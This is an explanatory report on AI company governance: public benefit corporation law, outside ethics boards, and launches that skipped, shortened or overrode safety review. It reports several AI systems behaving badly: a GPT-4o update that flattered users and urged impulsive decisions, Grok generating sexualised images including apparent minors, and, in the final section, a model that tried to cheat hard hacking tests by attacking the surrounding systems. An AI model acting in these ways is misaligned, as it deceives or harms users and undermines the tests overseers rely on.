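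Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly protects directors who turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors can hold back a profitable model without having to show that the delay will pay off later.

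Directors are permitted to be careful but not obliged to be, and few people can enforce their duty to balance. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so about 22,500 shares would be enough. While the company was private, shareholders needed the full 2%, which at that price would be worth roughly $30 billion. Going public therefore made it far easier to sue but not much easier to win, because Delaware's courts will accept a decision by informed directors with no personal interest in it unless no person of sound judgement could have approved it.

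A person harmed by a product can't sue under this law, because the directors owe no separate duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, though that person may still have an ordinary claim over the injury. The trustees of the LTBT are in a similar position to the directors. Their trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries, and its agreement lets the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders enforce it, but not the public.

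Delaware also requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic has promised to do so annually, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes a closing commentary from the trust. But the company chooses the measures it uses to assess itself. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

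If that happens, the first lawsuit might come from an investor worried about returns rather than safety. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, so an investor with $2 million of stock could also sue Anthropic for holding a model back too long.

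## Ethics boards and outside advisory councils

The public can't enforce the duties of an AI company's directors, but some technology companies have invited outsiders onto ethics boards. Most of these boards can only advise, though their members can also object publicly or resign, and companies have occasionally changed their plans afterward.

### What a company decides when it sets up a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces, starting with legal form. An internal board consists of employees, who hear about projects early and know whom to ask. But management can disband it at any time, and a member who objects to a launch may suffer for it at work. An external board is a separate organisation under contract to the company. Its members can object more freely, but they know only what is public and what the company chooses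 to tell them.

A company may withhold information from an external board, send it late or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise board members to cross-check several sources and to build good relationships with a few employees they trust. They expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to supply the most objective information, but few AI developers seem to have internal auditors who review models.

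The company usually picks an ethics board's first members. If the board then chooses their successors, the company can't gradually fill it with friendlier people. Schuett and colleagues would let a member be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision on a case. They also prefer indirect funding, because a company that pays the board directly can use the money to influence it.

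A contract can make an external board's decisions binding on the company. But Schuett and colleagues point out that the board can't force the company to comply, and that the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. If the penalty were $10 million and launching on time were worth $50 million, the company would do better to launch and pay, so the board would have made the launch more expensive without being able to stop it. The contract might also let the company's directors override the board, for instance by a majority as large as the board's own.

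Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a board with binding powers. They see an ethics board as an extra layer of protection and warn that it could do harm if other teams rely on it and assess risks less thoroughly.

### Google's council and the board promised to DeepMind

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI. Google planned to hold four meetings a year and publish a summary of the discussions. It closed the council about a week later, after employees had petitioned it to remove two controversial members and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

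Schuett and colleagues treat the episode as a warning that the wrong appointments can destroy a board. Google's employees had far more influence over the council than it had over the company. The council didn't last long enough to show whether outside advice changes products.

Little is known about the ethics board connected with Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had made the board a condition of the sale. In the following years, the companies did not disclose who sat on it or what it decided, so outsiders can't judge whether it affected any product.

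DeepMind also had an internal Institutional Review Committee, which is easier to assess. Schuett and colleagues write that it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This is evidence of what an internal committee can do, but it can't replace a record of the board that the founders reportedly wanted.

### Axon, face recognition and the Taser drone

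Axon sells body cameras and Tasers, a type of electric stun weapon, to police forces. Its ethics board could only advise, but in 2019 it apparently persuaded the company to abandon face recognition temporarily, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that police agencies wanted the technology but Axon refused because of concerns about bias, accuracy and oversight. He describes the technology of 2019 as not ready, so the board may have settled the matter for a company that already had doubts.

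In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also said they believed they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media. They acknowledged that Axon had rejected some of their other advice.

They resigned over a dispute about a drone that could fire a Taser. The board had spent more than a year on the idea, according to The Markup (2023). Axon proposed a small pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In the spring of 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls they would want.

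On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. The board had never considered using the drones against mass shooters. Before the announcement, its members pleaded with the company to hold back. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers and argued that the public needed to discuss the idea.

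Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June. Fortune (2022) put the board's size at 12, which is consistent with the vote, but Schuett and colleagues counted 11 members and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gave 13. The nine accepted that their role was "advisory only" but objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. The vote had covered only the police pilot, so launching the school drones would have bypassed the board.

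Axon paused the project within days of announcing it, as MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported. The digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked the board members who resigned and the people who had complained on social media. EFF was not neutral, because one of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked there. The resignations probably made the plan harder to defend, but Axon faced so much other criticism that week that it might have paused the project without them.

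Axon has since moved back towards both technologies. By September 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones, The Markup reported, though this doesn't mean it revived the Taser drone. In December 2025, six years after Axon's pause on face recognition, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of Axon cameras that use it, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Smith described the trial as "early-stage field research", not a product launch.

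Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the old board, told the Associated Press that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Axon had announced a replacement board in late 2022, but according to Schuett and colleagues it had a narrower role, which was to comment on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

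OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Its eight members included psychologists and specialists in how people use computers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They were to advise the company and ask it questions, but OpenAI would still make the decisions. It wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

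Within hours, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says he had not warned his staff. The council had met in person the week before, so OpenAI could have asked its members about the plan, but there is no public record that it did.

Altman wanted ChatGPT to treat adults like adults, and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. The businessman Mark Cuban replied that he didn't see how OpenAI could keep children out, and that nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots might be (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

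OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, known as adult mode, in January 2026. It had already told members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. They objected unanimously, arguing that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get access. One member mentioned people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

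OpenAI's own tests gave some support to the council's second objection. The company planned to estimate users' ages with software that had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have let as many as 12 million of them into adult mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gave a rate of about 10%, apparently for users of all ages.

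OpenAI had first scheduled the launch of adult mode for December 2025 and then for early 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to work on other products first but still intended to release it. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. On 6 September adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

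The council's advice was only one of several reasons to drop the adult chatbot. Engineers had trouble getting the models to write erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality. Some employees couldn't see how the feature served OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought it risked the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside". Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributed the decision to employees' and investors' concerns.

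OpenAI was also cutting back its consumer products generally and closed its video app Sora the same week. One academic quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) saw the retreat from erotica as "a pure business decision". Another analyst pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's statement that it would study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That was close to the council's main objection, though employees had raised similar worries. The timing suggests a weaker influence, since the council objected in January and in early March OpenAI was still promising to launch. The council's advice may have mattered more after newspapers reported the "suicide coach" remark, when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had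 contributed to users' deaths.

The council seems to have influenced features more easily when OpenAI already wanted them. The company consulted individual members on its parental controls, and their comments affected the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it had worked with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

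By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six council members. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, both among the original eight, were no longer listed. There is no public explanation for the change, and no evidence that it was related to adult mode.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false". She had opposed adult mode, but reports cited by TechSpot said that her dismissal was unrelated to any issues she had raised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* noted that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, relied on anonymous sources. The order of events doesn't establish which account is right. Beiermeister was an executive and did not sit on the council, so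 her case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats its outside advisers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a post stays on Facebook or Instagram. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board at a technology company that could make binding decisions.

Meta gave its Oversight Board a more independent structure than the other boards have. The company funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The board had an annual budget of $20 million. Meta kept some influence by choosing the trustees, but it can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off the members' pay.

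| Body | Members | Who chose the first members | Time and pay | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | 8 | Google | Four meetings a year planned; pay not stated | Advice |
| Axon's ethics board, until 2022 | About 12 | Axon's board of directors | Two official meetings a year; $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | Advice |
| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | 8 at first | OpenAI | Recurring meetings; pay not stated | Advice |
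| Meta's Oversight Board, as of 2023 | 22 | A formation committee | Part-time; reportedly a six-figure salary | Binding on individual posts |

A member of Axon's ethics board who attended both of the year's meetings would have earned $15,000. That is fair pay for occasional advice, but two meetings are too few to examine a company's products closely.

The Oversight Board's binding power does not extend to AI products. It could presumably order Meta to remove an AI-generated picture from Instagram, but not to withdraw the tool that made it. Meta's 2025 rules for releasing its most advanced models give the board no vote. Meta loses little if the board overrules it on one post, whereas a ruling against a chatbot could force it to withdraw an entire product. This probably explains why a company would accept binding decisions about posts but not about product launches.

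A similar board for launches would also have to work faster. The Oversight Board's members normally get at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting. Remote meetings need only two days' notice, so a launch board could avoid the long wait, but its members would still need time to understand the test results.

### What advisers gain by speaking out or leaving

Advisers without a vote can make themselves harder for a company to ignore by publishing their objections. Customers and journalists can then use those objections, and employees may threaten to leave. This works best when the company cares about its reputation with those people and doesn't yet depend on the product. Axon had not put face recognition on its cameras or sold a Taser drone when it stopped work on them, and OpenAI had no revenue from adult mode to lose. The social media tool that Axon withdrew may be an exception,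 but the evidence that the board contributed to the withdrawal comes from the board's own members.

A mass resignation attracts more attention than a critical report, but a board can do it only once. Axon's advisers had valued "an unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were still considering. They lost that view when they resigned, and by the time of the Edmonton trial Friedman was commenting as an outsider. Staying also carries a risk, because a company can point to respected advisers while ignoring their advice. The nine who left Axon had already tried persuasion, and they considered the school drones bad enough to justify resigning.

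A right to publish would give advisers some leverage before they reach that point. Axon's board issued two annual reports and had begun a public report on the drone pilot when the company announced its larger plan. The public learned of the OpenAI council's objections to adult mode from a newspaper, about two months after the meeting. If OpenAI had agreed to publish the council's advice before each launch, Altman could still have gone ahead, but he would have had to explain publicly why he disagreed with all of his advisers.

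## Launches that went ahead despite or without safety review

OpenAI shelved adult mode before release, but several other products reached users, some after safety staff had objected and others without the review they were supposed to get. In one case, the reviewers did their work, but the company shortened the review to fit a launch date.

The evidence for these cases is uneven. Microsoft and OpenAI have each admitted to one such launch. Witnesses who described others were under oath and so had reason to be careful, though some now run competing businesses. Internal documents record what people wrote at the time, but someone chose which to release. The evidence is weakest for cases that depend on former employees whom reporters did not name.

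### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before OpenAI or Microsoft released them. Microsoft (2023) described the process to the British government. A model that reached a capability level the two companies had agreed on went to the board before its first release or use in a product. Staff documented the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product and could add and test more safeguards.

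Each company could question the other's work, and OpenAI's reviewers did not depend on Microsoft's product managers for their jobs. But both companies made money from the same models, so they shared an interest in approving them. It is also unclear from Microsoft's description which company would prevail if they disagreed.

### GPT-4 in Bing, before the board had seen it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a new version of Bing that Microsoft quietly began testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did this without the board's approval.

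Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he reversed himself and said Microsoft had found that Bing "did run a small flight" (a trial on a limited number of real users) using an early version of what became GPT-4. He added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

This is the best-documented bypass of the group because Microsoft admitted it against its own interest. Shaw's initial denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with earlier models, so it had run more than one trial there, and Shaw could have confused them.

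It is less clear what OpenAI knew. In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft overrode OpenAI's advice as well as bypassing the board. But Madhyamam also wrote that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from people below the leadership, or if Microsoft asked about the idea and then didn't mention that the test had started.

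Natasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the directors. But if Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leaders about it, he may not have known about it.

Kokotajlo said the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". The board could have used the reports from India to demand changes, but there is no public evidence that it did. By approving the test afterwards, it also showed both companies that they could skip a review without penalty.

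Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and the chatbot soon told reporters that it wanted to be human. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that Bing might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it used the early model, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

Microsoft has a reasonable defence. It tested the model with OpenAI and then tested the chatbot itself, and it released the product in stages so that it could fix problems as they appeared. For example, it limited the number of exchanges in a conversation because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones. Shaw also said that a predecessor of the DSB had approved the launch. If the Journal was right that OpenAI employees warned Microsoft, then Microsoft overrode a partner's advice but did not bypass the joint review, since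 the reviewers could have approved the launch despite the warning.

### The model that nearly skipped the board

The second dispute about the DSB came out in *Musk v. Altman*. In a video deposition played in May 2026, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

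Murati checked with Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, and made sure that the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory. On her account, the attempt to bypass the board's review failed only because she did not take the chief executive's word.

McCauley testified that GPT-4 Turbo had raised this concern, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkari Forms. OpenAI announced that model in early November 2023, less than two weeks before the directors dismissed Altman. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If Murati was talking about the same model, her evidence supports the claim that Altman made the false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review.

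Molo also put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. That seems right in principle, because a chief executive who can decide when the rules apply makes the review optional. But Schizer was asked to assume that the facts were true, so his opinion is not evidence that they were.

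Altman denied under cross-examination that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He could have misunderstood the lawyers, or they could have told him something they later withdrew. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who was right about his conversation with the lawyers.

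A third complaint about the DSB concerns what Altman told OpenAI's directors. In the winter of 2022, he said the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports a similar finding by Farrow and Marantz, that Toner asked for the paperwork and discovered that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

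Neither account establishes that users got a feature before the DSB approved it, so this may not have been a bypass. The episode does show that directors can be misinformed about a review even when the reviewers have done their job. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman's summary until Toner asked to see the documents. Some of the New Yorker's material came from memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, although they wrote about events they were close to.

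### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the first major model the company tested under its *Preparedness Framework*, which was then five months old. The testers had one week to do the work.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the safety tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated the new procedure as an afterthought.

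A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a different account. He agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to finish the tests. His team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

Both accounts could be accurate. With enough people, a company can finish a fixed list of tests in a week, but finding problems that nobody has thought of depends on how long people spend looking. In a hypothetical case, testers have a 90% chance of finding a hidden flaw within four weeks, and are equally likely to find it in any week if they haven't already. Their chance of finding it in a single week is about 44%. The advisory group had the same difficulty, since it needed time to notice what was missing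 from the results.

According to the preparedness team's account, the team agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which had already passed, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The company had therefore committed to a date but not to a model. Testers could ask for the earlier version without asking executives to cancel the event, which is probably more useful than a theoretical right to stop the launch. The plan would have helped only if the testers had found the problem within the week.

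The evidence that this review was shortened is fairly strong, because an OpenAI representative confirmed the main facts. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. The preparedness team's verdict was "Let's not do it again", and the company promised more time in future.

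Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about more than one model, so his resignation is weak evidence about the GPT-4o tests.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's next problem with GPT-4o was an update that passed the company's tests and went live in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. It also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Altman called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (quoted in a picture caption in Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

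In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. During training, a model gets a higher score for better answers and learns to give more of them. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new score weakened the effect of the score that had limited flattery.

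Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests and gave the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. The test results were good, and the users liked it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said it felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone. Nobody formally reported flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it.

OpenAI chose the figures over the testers' impression, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". The testers' impression was the more independent evidence, because they were the only people in the process judging something other than users' approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win that approval and then judged it partly by whether users approved, so the comparison was bound to look favourable.

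This was a mild override. The testers had a vague worry rather than a firm objection, and OpenAI has not said which executive made the decision. The source is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, published after millions of people had seen the results. The account is probably reliable about the mistake, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing it, but outsiders can't check how strongly the testers expressed their concern.

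OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to develop tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates. These changes give testers' impressions more weight, and an expert tester who thinks a model feels wrong can now point to a written promise. But testers still can't veto a launch, and the same people as before decide how to respond to their concerns.

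### Meta's AI companions

Meta's safety staff objected to the company's rules for AI companions, which are chatbots with invented personalities that can act as a friend or romantic partner. Meta released them in early 2024. New Mexico's Attorney General obtained internal messages about the chatbots while suing Meta over harm to children, and Reuters reported on the messages when they became public in January 2026.

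In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as people under 18. Mark Zuckerberg seems to have accepted this. According to a message from the following month, he thought that adults should not have such chatbots and that younger teenagers should not have explicit conversations with any chatbot.

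On other points Zuckerberg wanted fewer limits than his staff did. According to a summary of a February meeting, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to let parents turn off the chatbots, but the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, saying this was Zuckerberg's decision.

Safety staff won one argument and lost at least one other, so this was a partial override. The messages are good evidence because employees wrote them at the time, when no lawsuit over chatbots was in prospect. But Zuckerberg wrote none of them, and a manager who wants to end an argument may claim the chief executive's support without having much of it. The messages are therefore weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided than of what his staff believed he had decided.

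Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the state of picking documents selectively. He said even these showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it prepared a new version. Parents waited nearly two years for something close to what staff had requested.

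### The chatbot rules that an ethicist approved

Meta's rules for its chatbots are a stranger case, because the reviewers agreed to them. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Jeff Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) described an internal document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. One of its examples of acceptable behaviour allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

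Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The review approved something it should have refused, so none of the three labels fits. Nobody is known to have objected, the company did not skip the reviewers, and there is no sign that it rushed them. The chief ethicist may never have reached the relevant passage in such a long document, or may have read it and accepted it because the legal department had. It is unclear from Horwitz's report which happened. In either case, a veto would not have helped, because the ethicist would not have used it.

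Meta's two cases are also hard to explain together as executives ignoring their safety staff. Some employees argued for stricter limits on companions, but others, including the person with "ethics" in their job title, approved looser rules than the company was prepared to defend in public.

### Grok's image tools

In late December 2025 the social network X, then owned by xAI, let its users edit any picture posted there by instructing Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users told it to undress women, and some did the same with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

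xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Several days later, with regulators in several countries already investigating, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that it was meant to refuse illegal requests.

Most of what is known about events inside xAI comes from unnamed sources. A former employee told The Verge, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long complained about "over-censoring" of Grok, and that he had been unhappy about restrictions on its image generator at a meeting before the scandal. Three employees who worked on safety or on the model's behaviour had recently announced that they were leaving. The Washington Post reported in February that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers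 that the tools could produce illegal sexual images, and that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

If the Post's sources are right, the launch was an override. The accounts agree, which makes them more credible, but the three outlets could have spoken to some of the same people, and former employees may have unrelated grievances. No internal document or sworn testimony yet shows who approved the editing feature or what that person had been told about it.

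xAI may not have had a formal review to bypass. Its published risk framework does not name anyone who must approve a release, and two or three people could hardly have examined every new feature of a chatbot and an image generator. Anyone who objected would have had to take it to Musk, who reportedly thought the existing limits were too strict.

xAI's record came up in *Musk v. Altman* as well. Musk tried to keep it out of the trial and failed, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety researcher whom Musk's side had called as a witness, rated xAI's approach to safety below OpenAI's, Sarkari Forms' copy of the trial report noted. She had not worked at xAI, so this was an outsider's opinion, but it was an awkward one for the side that called her.

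### Which disputes become public

Counting these cases is not a reliable way to estimate how often safety staff lose. When they quietly get a product changed or a launch moved, nobody has a reason to call a reporter. Staff who are overruled sometimes call one, though most of them probably don't.

The public record could make safety staff look weaker than they are while leaving out most of the launches that should worry people. As an invented example, suppose safety staff across the industry have 100 serious disputes with product teams and win 60. If 2% of the wins and 20% of the losses become public, outsiders hear about roughly one win and eight losses. They would conclude that safety staff lose nearly nine times in ten, when the true figure is four in ten, and they would not hear about the other 32 losses. The real leak rates are unknown, so no one can simply correct for them.

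The safety side won Murati's dispute with Altman, which became public two and a half years later. Outsiders know about that dispute and Kolter's two requests for delay only because both came out in the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, by refusing to sign OpenAI's standard agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares under such an agreement, and it dropped the clause in 2024. But several current employees who supported his public letter kept their names off it because they feared retaliation.

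A true account can also be doubted. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the test in India was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article and that Microsoft denied it, which was a fair reading at the time. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article has only the denial, so its readers could reasonably doubt the claim. If Microsoft had not rechecked its records, the clearest bypass on the list would still be one former employee's secondhand story.

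The cases also cannot be used to rank the companies. OpenAI appears most often, but many of its former employees have been willing to talk, a founder sued it, and it chose to explain at least one of its mistakes in detail. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear at all. They may have overruled their safety staff less often, or the staff they overruled may have kept quiet.

The table gives the label and the kind of evidence for each case.

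| Product | Who objected or was skipped | Who decided | Label | What followed | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in Bing, India, 2022 | DSB skipped; OpenAI reportedly advised against it | Microsoft | Bypass | The board approved it later | Company admission, after a denial |
| Three GPT-4 features, 2022 | DSB had approved only one | Unknown | Unclear | Toner checked the paperwork | Secondary accounts of a book and a magazine investigation |
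| Bing chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI, reportedly | Microsoft | Override of a partner's advice, if true | Microsoft limited the length of chats | Anonymous report |
| New model, probably GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | DSB nearly skipped | Altman, allegedly; Murati insisted on a review | Attempted bypass | The board reviewed the model | Sworn testimony |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Testers and advisory group had little time | OpenAI's leaders | Shortened review | OpenAI promised more time | Anonymous reports, largely confirmed by the company |
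| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI; no person named | Mild override | OpenAI withdrew it and changed its launch rules | Company post-mortem |
| Meta's AI companions, 2024 | Child safety staff | Zuckerberg, according to employees | Partial override | Meta suspended teenagers' access in 2026 | Internal documents filed in court |
| Meta's chatbot rules, until 2025 | Nobody known; the chief ethicist approved them | Legal, policy and engineering staff | None of the three | Meta removed the passages | Internal document, confirmed as genuine |
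| Grok's image editing, 2025–2026 | X's safety staff, reportedly | Not established; Musk reportedly opposed limits | Override, if true | xAI restricted the tool | Anonymous reports |

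## Launches that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

AI companies have also held models back because of safety test results. The evidence for these cases is biased differently from the evidence for overrides, because companies usually announce delays themselves and have good reason to make their decisions sound careful.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, including some of the training of GPT-6 Astra. A warning on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability gave the company another reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

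A written rule seems to have mattered here. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model this capable even if only OpenAI's staff use it. The company applied the rule while it was still unsure of Astra's abilities, though it could have spent August arguing that the evidence was inconclusive. But nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to apply the rule, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government "voluntarily".

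OpenAI said it encrypted its stored copies of Astra, set up monitoring that alerted people who could stop suspicious work, and kept most staff from using the model as a coding agent until it passed alignment tests. It did not restart a large training run for later versions until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

Astra, the model released on 3 September, was harder to misuse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%. Because Astra still complied with some requests, OpenAI added other filters and limited access to the most advanced hacking features. In another set of tests, the company gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56%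 of tests, and Astra never did.

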